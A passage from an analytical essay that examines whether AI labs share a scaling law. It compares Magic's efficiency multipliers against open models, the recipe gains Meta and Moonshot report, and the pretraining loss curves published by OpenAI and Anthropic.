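Magic attributes its advantage to tens of changes in architecture, optimizer, training objective and data. Comparing results across the four fields of research papers helps separate the effect of data from that of the other changes. A better optimizer should help about as much on mathematics papers as on computer science papers, but Magic's multipliers over the same open model are three to seven times as high on computer science papers. Much of that difference probably comes from the choice of training text. The lower multipliers, 12 to 22 on mathematics papers, are a better guide to how much the recipe helps in general, though data may have inflated even those. Measuring the recipe's effect without the influence of data would require training both recipes on the same data.

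Leaked test text is a smaller worry. Magic could remove overlaps only with its own training data, so the open models may have been trained on some of the papers, which would make Magic's lead look smaller than it is. In tests of factual knowledge, Magic found that Nemotron predicted specific numbers from medical documents surprisingly well, even after another model had reworded the documents. Selection is a more serious risk. Magic keeps a change to its recipe if results from three small models suggest that it will help at scale. If the test sets in the table guided those decisions, the recipe will look better on them than on text that nobody at Magic had looked at. Magic guarded against this in the knowledge tests by creating them after the V5 run had begun.

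Four runs are few for fitting a curve with a floor, but this has little effect on the multipliers because every open model's loss lies between losses that Magic's runs reached. Drawing straight lines between neighboring runs instead gives multipliers over V4 Pro of 61 on code, 46 on papers and 119 on reasoning, compared with the published 48, 45 and 127.

The small number of runs matters more when Magic extrapolates. It estimates that matching its largest model with V4 Pro's recipe would cost over $100 million. At a multiplier of 48, that would take 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations, eight times what DeepSeek used. The estimate assumes that the multiplier stays the same up to that scale, but DeepSeek's two models suggest that it changes. V4 Pro used 3.8 times as much compute as Flash, while on Magic's curve, going from Flash's loss to V4 Pro's takes only 2.0 to 2.3 times as much, depending on the text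 used to measure loss. If the two models share a recipe, DeepSeek's curve is flatter than Magic's. But they are only two models, and they differ in sparsity. *DeepSeek V4*, the developer's report, gives 1.6 trillion total parameters for Pro, about 33 times its active number, and 284 billion for Flash, about 22 times its active number.

Part of the gap may also come from how the labs split their compute between model size and training tokens. The open models were trained on hundreds or thousands of tokens per active parameter, which makes them cheaper to run but wastes training compute. With Besiroglu's constants for dense models, a compute-optimal run would match V4 Pro's predicted loss with a third of its compute, and Flash's with about a seventh. If Magic split its compute well, some of its lead comes from choosing a different model size. How much is hard to say, because sparse models favor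 more tokens per active parameter and Magic hasn't disclosed the size or token count of its runs. The dense law is also a poor guide to these models, because it predicts that matching V4 Pro's loss would take eight times as much well-split compute as matching Flash's, while the ratio on Magic's curve is about two.

The speed of Magic's improvement is another reason for caution. Magic reports that its July 2026 recipe was 21 times as efficient as its recipe from late 2024, and slightly less efficient than Nemotron's. The September recipe is 24 times as efficient as July's. Amodei estimated a factor of four per year for the whole field. A gain that large in two months could be real, but it could also appear if the newest training data happened to suit the tests.

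Even a correct multiplier is a poor guide to how well the finished product performs. The model Magic trained with 1.58 × 10²³ operations has a lower loss on mathematical reasoning than V4 Pro, 0.647 against 0.678. But after a short course of reinforcement learning, Magic's model solved 31 percent of a private set of 400 competition problems, while V4 Pro solved 65 percent. Nemotron, which has the lowest reasoning loss of the four open models, solved 27 percent. The developers of the open models presumably used far more compute for reinforcement learning than Magic did.

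### Two labs at nearly equal compute

The same measurements allow a more direct test of whether equal compute gives equal loss. Kimi K2 and V4 Flash come from different labs, and their training compute differs by only 16 percent. Their losses on code are 0.205 and 0.206. Dividing one model's multiplier by the other's, both measured against Magic's curve, gives their relative efficiency after adjusting for the difference in compute.

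| Text | More efficient model | Factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private code | V4 Flash | 1.1 |
| All research papers | V4 Flash | 1.7 |
| Mathematical reasoning | Kimi K2 | 1.2 |

When research papers are split by field, Flash is ahead by factors of 1.3 to 1.9. All of these gaps are within the factor of two that the restated claim allows, even though Flash trained on five times as many tokens per active parameter and the two labs chose their data independently. With V4 Pro and Nemotron added, the highest and lowest of the four multipliers still differ by less than a factor of two on code and on every group of papers, but they differ by a factor of 8.5 on mathematical reasoning.

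Magic's interests are less likely to have biased this agreement than Magic's own lead, because Magic gains nothing from making two competitors look alike. But the agreement partly depends on comparing models of different ages. K2 came out in July 2025, and SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* dates V4 Pro to April 24, 2026. If efficiency improves by a factor of four per year, V4 Pro's recipe should have been almost three times as efficient as K2's. Instead, V4 Pro looks less efficient than K2 on code, papers and reasoning. Either DeepSeek put its improvements into something other than loss per operation, such as more efficient use of long contexts, or K2's recipe was well ahead of DeepSeek's in 2025. If K2's recipe was ahead, the two labs would have been further apart at the time than the table suggests.

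Magic's lead also needs correcting for the models' ages. Fourteen months of progress at that rate would explain a factor of five over K2, but the gap of less than five months to V4 Pro would explain a factor of only 1.7. Even Magic's smallest multiplier over V4 Pro, 21 on mathematics papers, is much larger than 1.7. The claim of equal loss at equal compute therefore holds reasonably well among the open labs but fails for Magic, unless Magic's choice of data explains nearly all of the gap.

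### Gains over a lab's own earlier models

Labs that don't release a base model sometimes report how much compute a new recipe saves over their previous one. A lab can use the same test text and count compute the same way for both recipes, which removes several of the problems above. The comparison shows how quickly the lab is improving, but not how it compares with other labs.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026) reports that the company spent nine months rebuilding its pretraining, changing the architecture, optimization and data curation. Meta fitted a scaling law to a series of small models and found that the new recipe needs less than a tenth of the compute that Llama 4 Maverick, its previous model, needed to reach the same capabilities. The company also describes Muse Spark as significantly more efficient than the leading base models available for comparison. The announcement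 doesn't define the level of performance at which Meta made the comparison. Meta also kept the model's parameter count, architecture and training data secret, according to *Life After Llama*, so nobody outside the company can place Muse Spark on a plot like Magic's.

Moonshot reports a smaller gain in scaling efficiency, about 2.5 times over K2, in the abstract of its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, Moonshot retuned the batch size, learning rate, model shape and tokens per parameter for the new design, and the new recipe then reached the same loss on held-out data with about 2.5 times fewer operations.

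In its launch announcement, Kimi (2026) credits the gain to two changes in how information moves through the network, to sparser experts, and to better training and data recipes. Sparsity can explain little of it. K3 has 56 times as many experts as it activates for each token, compared with 48 in K2, and in earlier experiments Kimi Team found that a larger step, from 32 to 48, saved only 15 percent. Moonshot hasn't broken down the rest, so the share from data is unknown. It also hasn't disclosed how many tokens K3 trained on, according to 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a Chinese article on the model's pretraining. Without that number, an outsider can't calculate 6ND for K3 even with the weights.

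Magic estimates that Muse Spark is 3.3 times as efficient as K2, which links the two reports. If that is right and Muse Spark is more than 10 times as efficient as Llama 4 Maverick, then K2 was at least three times as efficient as Maverick. K2 and Maverick came out within about three months of each other in 2025, so Meta and Moonshot were further apart than the restated claim allows. By the same arithmetic, Muse Spark and K3 were within a factor of 1.3 of each other by the summer of 2026.

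That is the pattern one would expect if good methods spread within a year. However, the calculation combines gains that two companies measured on different text, at different scales and perhaps by different definitions of performance. Across Magic's test sets alone, the multiplier over K2 varies from 16 to 108, so the true factor between Muse Spark and K3 could easily be two or more, rather than the calculated 1.3.

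## Reading the loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have not released the base models behind GPT and Claude, but in late 2026 both published the pretraining losses of several generations of their models. Each lab measured loss on its own code and plotted it against time, whereas a scaling law relates loss to compute. Any conclusion about a shared law drawn from these curves therefore depends on assumptions about compute, which neither lab has disclosed.

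### OpenAI's thirteen models

Pachocki published OpenAI's losses on November 22, 2026, as a first step toward common safety limits based on loss, even though the losses help competitors see where OpenAI stands. The chart shows the losses of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on the same held-out code from OpenAI's codebase.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI has since reached losses below 0.8. The model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics had a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70.

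The loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between 2023 and 2025. As Mowshowitz notes, GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model from February 2025 with a loss of about 0.876. Steady improvement resumed with GPT-5.3 in 2026, but GPT-5.5 was only about level with GPT-4.5.

### METR's two lines

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's losses by release date, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. METR later gave a range of four to ten times, depending on the fitting method, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

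The range is wide because the steep line is based on at most six of the 13 models, since at least seven came out before the break. The rate of decline also depends on the starting point. From GPT-4.5 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by about 0.07 a year, three times as fast as METR's first line but less than half as fast as the second.

Standard scaling laws predict a slowdown instead. Suppose a lab's effective compute grows by the same factor every year. Effective compute is the number of operations the lab's old recipe would need to reach the new loss, so it grows with both bigger training runs and better recipes. Under the law L = E + K/C^γ, each year then removes the same percentage of the reducible loss, L − E. As the reducible loss shrinks, so does the amount removed. If the natural logarithm of effective compute rises by g a year, then

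yearly fall in loss ≈ γ × g × (L − E)

For the loss to fall seven times as fast from the same value, g must therefore be seven times as large. After that, g must keep rising for the loss to keep falling in a straight line.

### From loss to effective compute

Converting OpenAI's losses into effective compute requires a floor and an exponent, and OpenAI has published neither. For a fall from 0.80 to 0.76, the formula is

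increase in effective compute = [(0.80 − E)/(0.76 − E)]^(1/γ)

Besiroglu's refit gives a compute exponent of 0.18. With that exponent and a floor of 0.5, the ratio in brackets is 0.30/0.26 and the increase is about 2.2-fold. With a floor of 0.65, the ratio is 0.15/0.11 and the increase is about 5.6-fold. The refit used runs on a mixture of web pages, books, news and code, so its exponent may be wrong for OpenAI's code. The exponents in the Olmo Transformer fit imply about 0.115 instead, which would make the increases about 3.5-fold and 15-fold.

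| Assumed floor | Increase with exponent 0.18 | Increase with exponent 0.115 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 0.65 | 5.6 | 15 |
| 0.70 | 17 | 85 |

The floor has to be below the lowest loss any model has reached. Pachocki's remarks about 0.68 to 0.70 suggest he thinks it is lower still, but this leaves a wide range of possible values.

GPT-4.5 shows how badly the conversion can fail. OpenAI hasn't published the compute used for GPT-4 or GPT-4.5, but if GPT-4.5 used ten times as much as GPT-4, with a recipe no better, an exponent of 0.18 would fit the small drop in loss from 0.91 to 0.876 only if the floor were 0.81. OpenAI's later models have already gone below that. With floors of 0.5 and 0.65, the exponent would have to be about 0.04 and 0.06, respectively. The progress from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76 would then require more than a 100,000-fold increase in effective compute,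 which is hard to believe. If the tenfold guess is roughly right, something other than the scaling law probably kept GPT-4.5's measured loss from falling further, such as an inefficient training run or a change in how OpenAI measured loss.

The same conversion works for METR's slopes. If the two lines meet at a loss of 0.88 and the exponent is 0.18, effective compute would have to grow by the following factors per year.

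| Slope and loss | Floor 0.50 | Floor 0.65 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.022 a year, at 0.88 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.156 a year, at 0.88 | 10 | 43 |
| 0.156 a year, at 0.80 | 18 | 320 |

A 320-fold increase per year is not credible, so if the steep line is real, either the floor is well below 0.65 or the exponent for this code is higher than 0.18. The flat years in the first row need explaining just as much. Amodei estimated that better recipes alone are worth a factor of four per year, but OpenAI's total gain from recipes and bigger runs comes out at less than half that.

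### Catching up or speeding up

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition. gw guesses that five to six months separate Spud from the pretraining behind GPT-6.2. Outside estimates usually put the largest runs at three to four months, so OpenAI would have had time to fix its pretraining problems, apply the accumulated research and then scale up in a few possibly overlapping steps. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation and faults METR's analysis for omitting it.

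The numbers fit this account fairly well. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the model with a loss of 0.76 about three and a half years later, effective compute grew 13-fold if the loss floor is 0.5, or 120-fold if it is 0.65. That averages two to four times a year, no more than Amodei's estimate for recipes alone. Epoch AI's finding that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 also suggests that OpenAI was not scaling up its pretraining runs in 2025.

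The main rival explanation is that research itself has sped up, perhaps because AI systems now do some of it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes Pachocki's post as forecasting that a burst of better training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. This forecast doesn't show that AI caused the drop in 2026. OpenAI may also have used AI research tools to catch up, in which case both explanations are partly right.

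The two explanations lead to very different forecasts. At METR's steep slope, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of Pachocki's window, in about five months. If OpenAI has used up its backlog and effective compute now grows fourfold a year, the same drop would take about 15 months with a floor of 0.5 and four years with a floor of 0.65, again using an exponent of 0.18. A few more models should therefore help distinguish a one-time catch-up from a lasting change.

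### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan published Anthropic's curve on December 4, alongside OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that METR, in an update to its analysis, found that Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks this is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. If a general acceleration in AI research fully explained the break in OpenAI's trend, Anthropic's trend should show a similar break. Anthropic's weaker break is some evidence that much of OpenAI's was specific to OpenAI.

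The heights of the two curves aren't comparable, because each lab used its own code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, adds that readers can compare only the slopes. But a change of unit rescales the slopes along with the losses, so a drop of 0.1 a year at OpenAI is not the same as a drop of 0.1 a year at Anthropic. The ratio of two slopes within one lab's curve, like METR's 7.1, and the date of a break don't depend on the unit, but both could still change if the lab used different text.

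### The same loss but different capability

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that it doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds later. OpenAI's models from 2024 and 2025 are the clearest example. The figures below are from oaoage, and the last column is AECI, a capability index where higher is better.

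| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | AECI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 is not a reasoning model, so its lead of about 10 points over GPT-4o roughly measures the gain from better pretraining. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140, a smaller gain than o1's over GPT-4o.

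In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the effect in 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, from its release date and the loss of its base model, adjusted for differences between tokenizers. At a fixed loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year, about half of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models. The 95 percent confidence interval for that share is 35 to 75 percent, and Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to closed models.

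This helps explain why METR finds no break in ECI, or in its own capability index, around the time OpenAI's loss started falling faster. In a research note of December 5, METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, a skill that raises benchmark scores even if the base model's loss barely changes. They suggest that OpenAI's models have relied on lower loss and on this skill to different degrees over time. This fits the table, since OpenAI's gains in 2024 and early 2025 came mostly from reasoning while its loss stayed flat.

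Capabilities also began rising faster at different times in the two labs. In a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's ECI started rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both labs got the same boost from reinforcement learning, with Anthropic about a year behind. If so, a major method took about a year to have its full effect at a second lab, which is right at the limit of the restated claim. But reinforcement learning is applied after pretraining, so this delay is only weak evidence of how fast pretraining recipes spread.

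### Objections to the measurement

Several objections concern whether OpenAI's curve shows pretraining progress accurately.

If OpenAI didn't correct for the new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o, then GPT-4o and every later model look worse than they are. If the new tokens are, say, 3 percent longer on OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would correspond to 0.878 per old token, and its improvement over GPT-4 would be 0.032 instead of 0.006. Part of the flat stretch could then be an artifact, and the true ratio between the two slopes would be lower than seven. But the tokenizer changed in 2024, so it can't have caused a break in 2026.

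The held-out set is also small, as OpenAI admits. A small sample can easily make the whole curve too high or too low, but every model predicts the same text, so much of the sampling error cancels out in comparisons between models. Sampling error is therefore unlikely to cause a large drop over several models in a row. A bigger danger is that the code is unusual. It might, for example, rely heavily on a few programming tools that later training data happened to cover better.

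The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz considers this possible but doubts it. Ord also points out that OpenAI measured the loss on code, while labs have been training their newer models with more emphasis on code. More code in the training mixture would lower the loss on code without an equal improvement elsewhere. Raschka names the share of code in the mixture as one of the unglamorous choices behind future gains in pretraining.

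Ivanov offers a partial reply. For open models, the result was similar whether loss was measured on code, web text or a mix of other sources, and losses on the three kinds of text were strongly correlated. All of the test text was newer than the models' training data. These results make loss on code a reasonable stand-in for loss in general when comparing many models from different developers. They don't rule out that OpenAI added a lot of code to its training data in early 2026, which would produce a break on code and a much smaller one on web text. The kind of text can matter a lot when comparing individual models. Magic's multipliers over V4 Pro, for example, varied sixfold between kinds of text.

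Experiments by Patel and Han suggest that changes in data matter too much to ignore. They trained small models on every combination of data and model recipes from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data helped as much as multiplying compute by 12.0, compared with 3.7 for all the model improvements combined. Patel and Han caution that data quality may matter less for larger models, which can learn from almost anything. But if data accounts for even half of OpenAI's progress, the loss on one kind of text depends heavily on what the lab chose to train on.

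Labs can also change a model's loss without changing what the model can do. Kaplan warns that the makeup of the training data and the format of the evaluation both affect the loss. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has an infinite loss on ordinary text but could be as capable as any other model. Nobody has suggested that OpenAI or Anthropic manipulated the published figures, and they had little reason to before Pachocki's proposal.

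For scaling laws, the most important objection is that the horizontal axis shows time. Raschka asks for the same chart with training operations on that axis, and nobody has replied with one. Without it, a reader can't tell whether a lower loss came from a better training recipe or a bigger run.

### What the curves can show about shared scaling

Two labs that follow the same scaling law could publish very different curves of loss over time. For example, both might start at a loss of 0.90, with a floor of 0.5 and an exponent of 0.18. If the first lab quadruples its compute every year, its loss is 0.81 after one year and 0.74 after two. If the second keeps its compute constant for 18 months and then increases it 16-fold over the next six, its loss stays at 0.90 and then falls to 0.74. The second lab's curve has a sharp break even though its recipe, exponent and floor never changed. The different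 shapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves are therefore compatible with the strongest version of the claim, in which equal compute gives equal loss.

The loss curves are equally compatible with the labs having the same scaling law or different ones. A lab with a lower exponent could produce a similar curve by increasing its compute faster. The curves can't establish even the weakest version of the claim, that each lab's loss follows a power law toward a floor, because almost any smooth curve of loss against time can be made to fit a power law of this kind with the right history of compute.

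Two simple forecasting methods would have failed on these curves. Extending OpenAI's 2022–2025 trend would have predicted a drop of about 0.02 for 2026, but the actual drop was several times larger. Assuming that all labs improve at the same steady pace each year would also have been wrong for OpenAI and Anthropic before 2026, when one curve was nearly flat and the other kept falling.

To test the claim properly, both labs would have to disclose:

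- the loss of each base model in bits per byte on the same text, which should be new to both labs and include several subjects besides code;
- the training operations for each model, or its active parameters and training tokens, along with the number of unique tokens;
- the losses of smaller runs with one unchanged recipe at four or more scales, so that outsiders can estimate the exponent and the floor without mixing in changes to the recipe.

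The first item, a common text, would be the easiest to provide. An outside group such as METR could hold the text, and each lab could run its own models on it without releasing the weights. Kaplan says he is eager to work on shared measures, and Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI. But without compute figures, the results would show only which lab's models predict text better, not whether that lab has a better training recipe.

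With the first two items, one could check whether the gap between the labs' models is larger than a doubling of compute would explain, and how long any larger gap lasts. The third would show whether the curves are parallel. The runs would need to span a wide range of compute, because even after a thousandfold increase, exponents of 0.16 and 0.18 give reducible losses that differ by a factor of only 1.15. After a tenfold increase the factor is 1.05, which a small error in the floor or the tuning could hide.
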